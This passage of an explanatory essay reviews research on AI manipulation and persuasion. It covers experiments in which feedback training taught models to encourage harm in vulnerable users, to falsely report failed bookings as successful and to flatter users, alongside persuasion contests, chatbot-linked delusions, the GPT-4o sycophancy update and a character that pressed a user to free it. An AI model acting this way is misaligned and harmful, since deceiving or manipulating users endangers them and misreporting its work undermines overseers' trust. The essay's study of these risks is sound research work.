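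Suppose, with invented numbers, that a balanced article gets 6 clicks today and doesn't change the reader's preferences, so they click 6 times tomorrow. An outrageous article gets 5 clicks today but makes the reader angrier, so they click 10 times tomorrow. An ordinary system shows the outrageous article because it gets 15 clicks in total and the balanced one gets 12. Under the proposal, the trainer calculates tomorrow's clicks using the preferences the reader would have had after the balanced article. The outrageous article then scores 5 + 6 = 11, so the system shows the balanced one.

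This system has no incentive to change the reader, but it might still do so by accident. Farquhar and colleagues call the preferences "delicate" because it is hard to say what they should be and easy to do damage by deliberately interfering with them. Their method is safe only if the preferences are also stable, meaning that accidental effects are unlikely to be bad. They compare this to a puzzle box that comes apart if someone presses the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. It is unclear whether political beliefs are stable in this sense. The trainer also has to estimate how preferences would have developed otherwise, which experiments generally can't reveal beyond a single step.

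### An experiment with simulated users

These arguments show that training can reward manipulation, but not that a language model would learn it. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of whether one would. The researchers took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely, and trained it further on ratings from users simulated by other language models. The conversations lasted one or two exchanges and started from 128,000 different situations. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model to produce more replies like those with the best ratings and fewer like those with the worst.

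There were four kinds of conversation. In one that resembled therapy, users wanted approval for harmful habits such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage those habits. In another, the model tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed. The user couldn't see the failure, and the model learned to say the booking had succeeded or to question whether the trip was a good idea. When users asked whether to try something harmful, it learned to leave out the risks. When they asked political questions, it learned to agree with even the most extreme views. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training.

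In the therapy conversations, the researchers then made only some users vulnerable, meaning that they would reward harmful encouragement, while the others rewarded good advice. Even when just 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harm in those users and give the rest good advice. It had to tell the two groups apart to get the highest score, because encouraging harm in everyone would have lowered its ratings from the other 98%. The users' descriptions of themselves helped it do this, since the researchers had described the vulnerable ones as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The targeting persisted when the descriptions no longer mentioned gullibility.

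Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harmful behaviour by mixing standard safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total. This barely reduced the behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests. They also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often helped. In the booking task, however, this filtering made the model switch from lying about bookings to talking users out of booking, which is harder to spot. Scores on tests for sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with its user, often differed little from the original model's, and did not differ when only 2% of users were vulnerable.

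Earlier experiments mostly told an AI what to argue for, but this model learned to manipulate from the ratings alone, without being told to. That makes the experiment some of the most direct evidence that manipulation can arise by accident. It doesn't support the strong claim, because the model mostly learned to give people approval they already wanted, and nobody was trying to resist it. The researchers also admit that one of the four set-ups was unrealistic, because users who took the harmful advice always had a good experience. Training over conversations of up to ten steps was unstable and didn't make the behaviour significantly worse, so the experiment provides little evidence about slow manipulation.

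The largest doubt concerns the simulated users. *PRISM-X* (2026), which compared human and simulated users of personalized models, found that sycophancy escalated on both sides in conversations with people, but that when a simulated user became more flattering, the model became less so on its next turn. Simulated users were also more flattering from the start. Williams and colleagues' conversations were too short for much escalation, but their simulated users might still have rated harmful encouragement higher than real people would.

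Training on real people's reactions has produced a milder problem than encouraging drug use. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a model trained on users' reactions to its messages, including "Love" reactions. The model learned to get approval without deserving it, and began to overuse phrases such as "bye, sending love!" that had earned "Love" reactions before. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8% in the most strongly trained version, which sometimes repeated the word over and over.

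In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to compete for simulated customers, voters and social media users. A 6.3% increase in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, and a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation. On social media, 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The models did this even though they were instructed to stay truthful. These percentages are relative, so disinformation could nearly triple and still appear in only a small share of posts if it was rare to begin with.

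There is also some evidence that such habits spread between tasks. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to get high scores on programming tasks without doing them properly. The model also became more sycophantic, although it hadn't been rewarded for sycophancy. Using a second model trained to detect such cheating reduced it, including in areas the detector hadn't been trained on.

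### Which changes of mind are legitimate?

The formula alone can't establish whether it was wrong to change Bob. The same numbers could describe a pupil who hates the first piano lesson, comes to love playing, and is glad that the teacher persisted. Carroll and colleagues note that people's judgement of the AI in their model changes with the story, even when every number stays the same. The reason that conversion to a conspiracy theory is worse than learning the piano must therefore come from outside the formula.

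One possible baseline for judging manipulation is what would have happened without the AI. But *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* points out that this baseline is unclear for a news feed, since the alternative might be random articles, the newest articles, a competitor's feed, or no feed at all. People might also have become more extreme on their own, in which case an AI that let this happen would count as harmless. Counting all intentional influence as manipulation would be too broad, because it would include a tutoring program that teaches students.

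The paper suggests asking people directly. A platform could ask users how much time they would like to spend on it next month, and later ask whether they approve of how they have changed. Asking beforehand gives some protection, but asking only afterwards gives much less, because Bob the conspiracy theorist would approve. However, people often can't judge a change before they have been through it, as Derek's ambition shows. Dai's worry about well-meaning AI advisers involves the same difficulty, since the person judging the change is also the one going through it.

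### Reading intent in a model

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) offers a precise test of intent that doesn't depend on what a system feels or experiences. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) restates it in plain words. A system intentionally causes an outcome if that outcome is the reason it chose its behaviour over an alternative. This is the case if the system would have done just as well with the alternative had the outcome been guaranteed anyway.

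In the language app example, the test is whether the chatbot would still have a reason to mention the drop-out rate if the user were certain to renew. If a plain answer would then achieve its goals equally well, it mentioned the rate in order to get the renewal. The definition also implies that a system can't intend an outcome it can't influence.

The test is hard to use on a real model because it requires knowing what the model is trying to achieve. Developers know what they rewarded, but the model may have learned something else. The model's own account isn't reliable either. When Williams and colleagues let their trained model write out its reasoning before replying, the reasoning often showed a willingness to manipulate users, but nearly always justified this as being for the users' own good. This would look like evidence of intent if the reasoning reflected how the model reached its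 replies, but earlier studies had found that written reasoning can differ from the process that produces the answer. Williams and colleagues thought the training had taught the model to justify whatever had earned high ratings.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on scheming AI with earlier attempts to teach apes language, and urges caution with words that imply a mind. It argues that a model deceives someone only if it gives them false information while privately representing the truth, and that researchers who can't show both should be careful about calling it deception. By that standard, the model that claimed a failed booking had succeeded is a fairly strong case, because it had received the error message. The model that encouraged drug use is a weaker case, because nobody showed that it still represented the advice as bad.

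A definition that leaves out intent would also count harmful remarks that a system made once, by chance, while trying out different replies. Financial regulators in the United States require market manipulation to be intentional, while those in the United Kingdom don't. The EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques that are used "purposefully", and *Strengthening the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting that word as planning towards an objective, without assuming that the system thinks like a person.

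## How persuasive are AI systems compared with people?

It is hard to establish whether an AI system intends to change someone's mind, but researchers can still measure how far it succeeds. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it became superhuman at general intelligence. That year Huang and Wang combined the results of earlier experiments and found that AI systems were, on average, no more persuasive than people. By 2024 language models could write political messages about as persuasive as an ordinary person's. The same year, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4 had weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories for at least two months.

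The idea spread faster than evidence for it accumulated. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) cites Altman's forecast and describes a team of language models that prepares and argues whole competitive debates. The system won 85% of 20 simulated rounds against arguments written by people. But another language model chose the winners, and the only human judges were five debate coaches who rated some of the arguments. Nobody tested whether the system changed anyone's mind, so this is weak evidence about persuasion.

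### Contests with ordinary people

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another participant or GPT-4 online for ten minutes. Each person argued an assigned side of a question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, and rated their own agreement from 1 to 5 before and after. In half of the debates, the opponent received the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

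The odds that someone ended up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher against GPT-4 with this information than against a human without it, though the true increase in odds could plausibly be anything from 26% to 161%. The rise in probability is smaller. If 30% of people would reach some level of agreement after debating a human, an 81.2% increase in the odds would bring that to about 44%. When GPT-4 didn't have the personal information, the odds were 21.9% higher than against a human, a difference that could easily be chance. Humans who had the information did no better than humans without it.

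The original article also concluded that personal information made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew this conclusion in *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error, because the difference between GPT-4 with and without personal information was no longer statistically significant. The experiment therefore shows that GPT-4 with personal information was more persuasive than ordinary people, but not that the information was the reason. People also tended to become more attached to the side they were assigned to argue, except when they debated GPT-4 with personal information, so part of its advantage may be that it provoked less resistance.

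Human persuaders in an experiment like this may not try very hard, so Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid them for results in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Some of the 1,242 participants took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Others were persuaders, who earned money when a quiz taker chose the answer they were told to promote. Quiz takers worked alone, or chatted with a human persuader or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Human and AI persuaders promoted the right answer about half the time. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might be unhelpful.

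Quiz takers chose the promoted answer 67.5% of the time when Claude promoted it and 59.9% when a paid person did. Both figures overstate the effect of persuasion. People working alone got 70.2% of the questions right, so without any persuasion they would have chosen the promoted answer about 70% of the time when it was right and 30% when it was wrong, or about half the time overall. Claude therefore raised the rate by about 17.5 percentage points, and the paid humans by about 10. Claude's lead over the humans was 3.5 points when it argued for right answers, which people mostly chose anyway, and 10.3 points when it argued for wrong ones.

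Claude's lead began at about 13 points and shrank by roughly a point with each question, which would leave it about 4 points ahead by the tenth. Most of the decline came from questions where Claude promoted the wrong answer. When quiz takers stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it, they sided with Claude less often afterwards, 60.5% of the time instead of 72.6%. The same experience with a human persuader made no such difference. This is mildly reassuring about trusted AI advisers, since people learn to discount an AI that misleads them. But Claude promoted falsehoods in half of its conversations, and people could partly judge the questions for themselves. A politician would have far less chance to learn to distrust an adviser that lied once a year.

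In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3, a model from a Chinese company, did less well. It persuaded people slightly more often than human persuaders did, but the overall difference could be due to chance. It was significantly more persuasive than people only when arguing for wrong answers. The comparison is also weaker because the researchers reused the human results from the first experiment instead of testing people and the model side by side.

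Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) combined results of this kind in *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models*. They searched until May 2025 for experiments that directly compared AI with people, and kept seven studies with 17,422 participants. On average, AI was more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, a difference that could easily be chance. On a 0 to 100 scale where people's ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, that is half a point.

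The individual results differed much more than chance would explain, and the average obscures those differences. About 40% of the participants had read messages by GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, which were old models by then, and seven of the twelve comparisons used a single message instead of a conversation. When the researchers analysed these differences together, conversation appeared to help AI a lot. But the same analysis implied that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4, which suggests that twelve results are too few to separate so many causes. The meta-analysis is reasonable evidence that AI systems up to early 2025 had no general advantage over people, but it doesn't cover later systems.

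From late 2024 to early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on Change My View, a Reddit forum where users post their own opinions and give a "delta" to anyone who alters them. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, some while claiming to be a rape victim or a trauma counsellor, and the researchers used a language model to guess users' age, ethnicity and politics from their past posts. They did not ask users for consent, and the forum banned undisclosed AI comments. After the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, Reddit threatened legal action, the university issued the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish. A draft had claimed that the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as human ones. That claim is hard to assess without a published paper, and the human comments came from ordinary users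 who had no particular reason to do their best.

### Size, training and instructions

Language models usually improve as developers make them larger, so scale alone might make AI a superhuman persuader. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*. In spring 2024 they showed 25,982 US adults either no message or a message of 150 to 250 words about a policy issue. The messages came from human researchers or from one of 24 language models of widely varying sizes.

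A message from a model of average size moved readers by 5.8 percentage points (pp). On the simplest estimate, each tenfold increase in a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that it learns in training, added about 2.9 pp. The best-fitting curve was flatter, and implied that a model with 100 times as many parameters as the researchers assumed for the largest ones would gain only 1.25 pp. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo, among the best models of the time, were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters, and no model was significantly more persuasive than the human messages. The smallest models seem to have done badly mainly because they wrote incoherently or went off topic. Large models already avoided these mistakes, so they could not improve further in this way.

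In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models argue with 76,977 UK adults about 707 political issues, in conversations that lasted nine minutes on average. Talking to the AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive than reading a message written by the same model.

Models trained with more computing power were still more persuasive, by about 1.6 pp for each tenfold increase. At that rate, a gain of 10 pp would take about two million times as much computing power. Training methods had a larger effect. OpenAI released two versions of GPT-4o that were the same size but differed in post-training, the later stage in which a developer shapes how a model responds to people. The March 2025 version was 3.5 pp more persuasive than the August 2024 version.

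The researchers also trained models to persuade. Training a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no measurable difference. A second method used 56,283 conversations to train a separate model to predict how much each possible reply would shift the listener. The persuader then drafted at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one predicted to have the largest effect. This made freely available models 2.3 pp more persuasive, and raised a version of Meta's Llama small enough to run on a laptop from about 6 pp to 9 pp, level with the older GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only about 0.6 pp, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter.

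This method puts into practice the search over replies that could, in theory, make an AI extraordinarily persuasive. Choosing among 12 to 20 drafts at every turn gained between almost nothing and 2.3 percentage points over the whole conversation. The researchers consider this a lower bound because the drafts at each turn all followed the same strategy. Better predictions would also help. Even so, the result suggests that the difficulty is predicting which reply will work, which can't be solved by producing more drafts.

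Information about the listener helped even less. Telling the model a person's initial opinion and reasons, or training it on that information plus details such as age and party, added 0.4 pp on average and always less than 1 pp. This fits the corrected result for GPT-4, but it is only weak evidence against the argument that an AI would be dangerous because it knew its target well. An adviser could learn much more from years of someone's correspondence than from a few survey answers.

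The model's instructions mattered more. The researchers compared eight, including a simple one to be as persuasive as possible. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for the simple instruction. Some techniques that human campaigners use, such as framing an issue around the listener's moral values, did worse than the simple instruction.

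Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. Across all the conversations, an automated fact-checker, which the researchers validated against professionals, judged 81% of the AI's claims accurate. When the newer GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. It was more persuasive than its predecessor, but its accuracy was about 13 pp lower. For the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions, the researchers estimated an effect of 15.9 pp, or 26.5 pp among people who had initially disagreed. Such an AI made 22 checkable claims per conversation, compared with fewer than six for the average persuader in the study, and about 30% of its claims were inaccurate.

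Lying doesn't seem to have made these models persuasive. When the researchers told one model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The likelier explanation for the false claims is that a model told to produce many facts runs out of accurate ones.

### Contests with experts

By late 2025, the open question was how AI would do against skilled, highly motivated human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 6,923 participants between October 2025 and May 2026, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions, then exchanged typed messages with a partner who argued for it. The partner was either a person or one of several leading AI models, with instructions to use facts and evidence. The researchers didn't tell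 participants which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

To find talented amateur persuaders, the researchers ran a tournament in which 1,154 people competed over four rounds, and invited roughly the top tenth. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters voted on which policy positions to argue and did about eight hours of paid research. The canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. Everyone except the ordinary survey workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the tournament winners and debaters were also paid more for each conversation in proportion to how well they did against the AI.

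| Human persuaders | Hourly pay | Effect compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary survey workers | £12 | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | £30 | 9.7 pp | 4.1 pp |

The AI systems beat every group. Their 4.6 pp lead over elite debaters is based on the AI's average over three experiments. Using only the AI conversations from the same experiment as the debaters, the lead was 6.0 pp. The 6.0 pp figure is the fairer baseline for judging the coaching, because the 4.1 pp in the last row also comes from a single experiment.

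The coaching took two four-hour sessions. Debaters could chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener. They could also pick any moment in those conversations and see what the AI would have said instead. Afterwards they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims. But they were only 1.0 percentage points more persuasive than before, a difference that could be due to chance.

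Averages could hide a few exceptional persuaders, so the researchers also estimated each person's effect. The most persuasive person was a coached debater, at 9.9 pp, compared with 13.9 pp for the AI on the same measure. These estimates were adjusted towards each group's average, because a person with only a couple of dozen conversations can score highly by luck. Without this adjustment, 3 of the 318 human results were significantly better than the AI's, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance if everyone had been as persuasive as the AI.

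People within each group also differed little in persuasiveness after the researchers accounted for chance. This counts against the idea that a rare genius would be far more persuasive than everyone else, at least in typed conversations about policy. But a charismatic person's looks, voice and reputation don't come across in a chat window, so the experiment can't show how much they matter elsewhere.

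AI was most useful for winning over opponents. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. AI's lead was somewhat smaller among people who said they knew more about the issue, but it was still more than 5 percentage points.

### Why the AI systems won

The most obvious difference was speed. An elite debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI sent 294 words in less than a second. To test whether this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues added a slowed-down AI that took about 92 seconds to write each message of about 55 words. The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to an estimated 0.0 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way.

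The researchers think the AI's advantage came from claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. The full-speed AI made about 37 and the slowed-down one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, claim density explained 89% of the differences in average persuasive effect. When the researchers compared conversations with similar numbers of claims, they no longer found a significant difference between AI and people. Participants' ratings also fit this account. Slowing the AI down lowered their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned by about 12 points out of 100 each, and their ratings of how well they felt understood by about half as much.

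This evidence isn't conclusive, because the researchers changed the length and speed of the AI's messages together, and nobody randomly varied the number of claims on its own. The number of claims predicted the effect better than the number of words did, but persuaders who make many claims may differ in other ways. Even if the number of claims does matter, there are several possible reasons. Each claim might persuade a little, a long list might be more likely to include an argument that suits the listener, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

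Accuracy made little difference to persuasion. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Participants who heard more falsehoods were hardly more likely to think that their partner had lied or made things up, and participants said they learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Some of the models were more accurate than the people they competed with, so the experiment doesn't show that AI persuaders must be inaccurate.

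This account also helps explain earlier results. When GPT-4 debated ordinary people, its instructions limited it to one or two sentences at a time, so its opponents wrote more than it did. Without personal information about its opponents, it had no clear advantage. In the quiz experiment, Claude wrote about 70 words per question and its human rivals wrote 14. Liu and colleagues thought Claude's confident wording might explain its persuasiveness, because it used more words like "completely" and "totally". But the AI systems that beat the champion debaters used fewer such words than people did.

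If AI systems are more persuasive because they make more claims, that advantage probably has a limit. The earlier experiments with 19 models suggested that each claim added about 0.3 pp. At that rate, the full-speed AI's 25 extra claims would have added 7.5 pp, but its lead over the slowed-down one was only 4.2 pp. Later claims may therefore add less than earlier ones. People also need time to read the claims. Six replies of 294 words each take about seven minutes at a typical reading speed, which is half of a 14-minute conversation.

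When leading AI systems were limited to short, slow messages, they did about as well as well-prepared champion debaters. If they knew of words with some special power over people, they should still have had an advantage, so the tie is some evidence against mind hacking. The systems showed an impressive but human level of skill, combined with a superhuman ability to write long messages quickly. However, they were instructed to argue with facts, so the experiment doesn't rule out that some other approach would work better.

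### Getting people to give money

People can give ratings at no cost, so the fourth experiment asked them to donate money. Participants talked with an AI or a professional canvasser about the charity Save the Children, or with an AI about something unrelated. They could then donate any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassing firm had experience with the charity, having raised more than £800,000 for it between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, the model that had done best in the other experiments, and it was instructed to explain what a donation would achieve.

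People gave about 21p more than the control group after talking with the AI, more than three times the gain of about 7p after talking with a canvasser. The AI persuaded slightly more people to give, and those who did gave larger amounts. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers.

This is the best evidence so far that AI's advantage extends from stated opinions to actions. But the action was small. Participants gave a well-known, uncontroversial charity part of a bonus they had just received from the researchers. The experiment doesn't show whether an AI could get people to do something they were strongly reluctant to do, or something that required a real sacrifice. The canvassers were also presumably more used to talking than to typing, which may have put them at a disadvantage.

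### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again. Of those who had discussed policy, 2,782 rated the same positions again, typically ten months after their conversation. In this group the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp to 1.9 pp, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp, which is indistinguishable from zero. The AI's lead had shrunk to 1.5 pp. The researchers had preregistered the original experiments but not this follow-up.

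About four and a half months after their conversation, participants who had discussed Save the Children received another £1 and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on how much participants gave this time.

Other studies also found that much of the effect fades. In the experiments with 19 models, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026), 1,104 Democrats in the United States spent five minutes talking with a chatbot, either about how Republicans think about the environment or about cats and dogs. The conversation about Republicans made participants feel warmer towards them, but most of the change was gone after a week.

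The decline seems to slow down over time. About 14% of the AI's effect remained after ten months, whereas almost none would have if it had shrunk by 60% every month. This comparison is rough because the figures come from different experiments with different models. Still, an effect that lasts ten months is hard to explain as participants telling researchers what they wanted to hear.

The fading is a serious obstacle for a campaign that talks to voters once in spring and hopes to change their votes in autumn, but it matters much less when people act straight away and can't undo what they did. The participants who gave money to Save the Children had already given it by the time the effect wore off, and the same would be true of a gatekeeper who had released an AI. An AI that people talk to every day could also renew its influence before it faded. None of these experiments tested whether the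 effects of repeated conversations would add up, and in the quiz experiment Claude became less persuasive with repetition, at least when it was promoting false answers.

### Which claim the experiments support

There is now strong evidence for the weak claim that AI systems outdo the best human persuaders in typed conversations between strangers. The experiments were large, the human competitors were skilled and well paid, and the AI was more persuasive on all ten policy issues. Altman's forecast looks right in this narrow sense, since the systems that won were not superhuman at everything else.

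Several features of the contest favoured the AI. Participants couldn't paste text into the chat, which kept people from using a chatbot but also from using arguments they had written in advance, and they couldn't type while waiting for a reply. The researchers tested no politicians, experienced salespeople or negotiators. All participants had signed up for paid online studies, and some people who would refuse to discuss politics with a stranger might also be harder to persuade. Outside a study, many people would leave such a conversation long before 14 minutes.

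Not all of the evidence is independent. Ben Tappin, a researcher at the London School of Economics, co-authored both studies of model size, as well as the quiz experiment and the contests with experts. The UK government's AI Security Institute funded the contests with experts, and its policy prevents the researchers from sharing most of the transcripts, partly because people could use them to train more persuasive models. Outsiders can re-analyse the ratings, but they can't check most of the conversations.

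These results don't support the strong claim that an AI could talk almost anyone into almost anything. After talking to some of the best AI systems available, more than half of the people who had opposed a policy still didn't support it, even though they had nothing to lose by changing their minds. The results are only weak evidence about what a far more capable system could do, but they show that existing systems are far from mind hacking.

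The middle claim is harder to judge because it concerns an AI with access, trust and time, while the AI systems in these experiments had only a few minutes with a stranger. A friend or a doctor might also do much better than the champions. For the trusted adviser, the most important finding may be that participants could hardly tell false claims from true ones. An official who can't tell them apart would have to rely on the adviser's past record or on someone else to check the claims.

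## What has happened outside experiments?

Some people who talked to chatbots for days or months about things that mattered to them have come away with beliefs or attachments that frightened them or their families. Writers on AI risk cite several of these cases as early signs of mind hacking. In most of them, though, nobody seems to have intended the outcome. A chatbot accidentally reinforcing a belief that someone was already inclined towards is weak evidence about what a system could do to someone it deliberately targeted.

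### Two engineers

The usual first example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who believed that LaMDA was sentient, published his conversations with it and lost his job. His case is stronger evidence than a survey rating in one respect, because he acted on his belief. But a language model trained on human writing will readily talk about its feelings when asked, and nothing suggests that LaMDA was trying to get him to do anything.

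*How it feels to have your mind hacked by an AI*, a LessWrong post from January 2023, is a first-person account by a software engineer who had studied AI safety for several years and knew how language models work. He had thought Lemoine was being ridiculous. On Character.AI, a service where users design characters to chat with, he wrote one line telling the model to play a superintelligent AI that offers the ideal girlfriend experience. After talking to this character for hours at a time over several days, he enjoyed its company more than that of 99% of people.

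The character asked whether it was ethical to keep it imprisoned for his entertainment, and asked again when he avoided the question. He finally answered that he couldn't free it because he had no access to the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up. He then began planning to train another model on their conversations so that the character could live on with a better memory. A friend later pointed out that training on the conversations would have taught the new system his psychological weaknesses.

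His attachment ended when he restarted the chat with the same opening line. This time the character boasted that it had learned to manipulate people and wanted a world order run by AIs. The same line had produced a wronged captive and then a villain, which suggests the model was continuing a story each time and had no lasting plan. He suspected it was repeating ideas about AIs from fiction.

He believes he might have been unable to resist releasing a real superintelligence, but he never had the power to release anything. One reader said that he, like Lemoine, had talked to the AI as if courting it and had overlooked its contradictions. Another replied that this was the point, since he was deceiving himself on purpose to have a certain kind of experience, and the author agreed. He knew all along that he was talking to an AI. His account is good evidence that technical knowledge doesn't prevent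 attachment, but much weaker evidence about people who don't want to play along. In that way it resembles the AI-box game in which the gatekeeper became too invested in his part to step outside it.

### Delusions

More serious cases involve people who lose touch with reality during long conversations with chatbots, which journalists often call "AI psychosis". The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in 2023 that chatbots might feed delusions in people prone to them, and by 2025 he and others were describing apparent cases. Case reports can show that a chatbot agreed with someone's delusion, but not how often this happens or whether the person would have become ill anyway.

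A chatbot might cause delusions in a healthy person, or trigger them in somebody vulnerable. It might also do neither, and a person who is already becoming ill might spend more and more time talking to it and work it into the delusion. All three would look much the same to a relative who finds the chat logs afterwards. The experts cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* think chatbots reinforce harmful thoughts particularly in people with a history of mental health problems, which favours the second explanation but doesn't rule out the others.

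The most widely quoted figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, that is about 560,000 people. It also estimated that 0.15% show explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap.

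OpenAI warned that its detection system wrongly flags some people, which can greatly inflate estimates of rare conditions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 300 of every million users really have such a condition. If the system finds all of them but also wrongly flags one in every 2,500 other users, it will add about 400 false cases and report 700 per million, or 0.07%, more than twice the true rate. The system could also miss people, which would lower the estimate.

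The weekly rate of 0.07% also doesn't establish that chatbots cause psychosis, because some users would have psychotic symptoms anyway. The World Health Organization estimates that roughly 0.3% of people worldwide have schizophrenia. If ChatGPT's users were typical, about 2.4 million of them would have it, not counting other causes of psychosis, and some would show signs of psychosis in their chats every week even if ChatGPT harmed nobody. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because many people with schizophrenia are well in any given week or never mention their symptoms to a chatbot. To show that chatbots cause psychosis, researchers would need to compare similar people who do and don't use them, or find that new cases rise as use spreads.

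OpenAI's data show that a model's replies to people in this state depend heavily on its training. In more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, chosen to make models fail, the updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 92% of the time according to an automated check, compared with 27% for the previous version. But clinicians who rated replies in this area agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, and OpenAI measured the replies, not what happened to the users.

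Two deaths have led to prominent lawsuits. *Mind Hacked by AI*, an episode of the Cognitive Revolution podcast, describes the case of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who died by suicide after chatting extensively with a Character.AI chatbot based on a *Game of Thrones* character. His mother sued, and Character.AI and Google agreed to settle in January 2026. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* mentions the other case, in which an American high school student's family alleges that ChatGPT guided him to take his own life. OpenAI has denied in court that ChatGPT caused his death.

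Neither the settlement nor the allegations establish what caused these deaths. The lawsuits are also about a different question from the one that concerns writers on mind hacking, because a court can find a company responsible for a careless design without anyone showing that the chatbot was trying to bring about a death. Legislators can also regulate companion chatbots without such evidence.

### The update that flattered users

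On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. This is the clearest case of a company accidentally making its chatbot more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) said that the update had unintentionally made the model try to please users by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions" and reinforcing negative emotions.

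The cause was mostly a change in what training rewarded. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and according to OpenAI's explanation, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, this weakened the main signal that "had been holding sycophancy in check". Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes a longer extract in which OpenAI said that changes involving memory and fresher data may also have contributed, although each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

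According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers thought before the release that the model seemed slightly "off", but nobody had told them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead with the release because users in trials rated the new version well. Those ratings couldn't reveal the sycophancy, because people tend to like being agreed with.

OpenAI wanted satisfied users, and nothing indicates that it wanted to encourage delusions. Training rewarded the model for agreeing because users approved when it agreed with them, as in the experiment that trained a model on simulated users' ratings. The episode also resembles Beth Barnes's 2021 forecast that assistants would learn to give people good arguments for what they already believed. However, the update lasted a few days, so it can explain only a small part of the wider reports of delusions. OpenAI described the risks but did not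 count cases of harm.

### Personas that spread

In *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Adele Lopez (2025) describes reading hundreds and possibly thousands of Reddit accounts to find out what chatbots were doing with users who seemed to have developed delusions. She concluded that psychosis was the exception, and that more often a user came to believe they had "awakened" a conscious personality in their chatbot and then began posting on its behalf.

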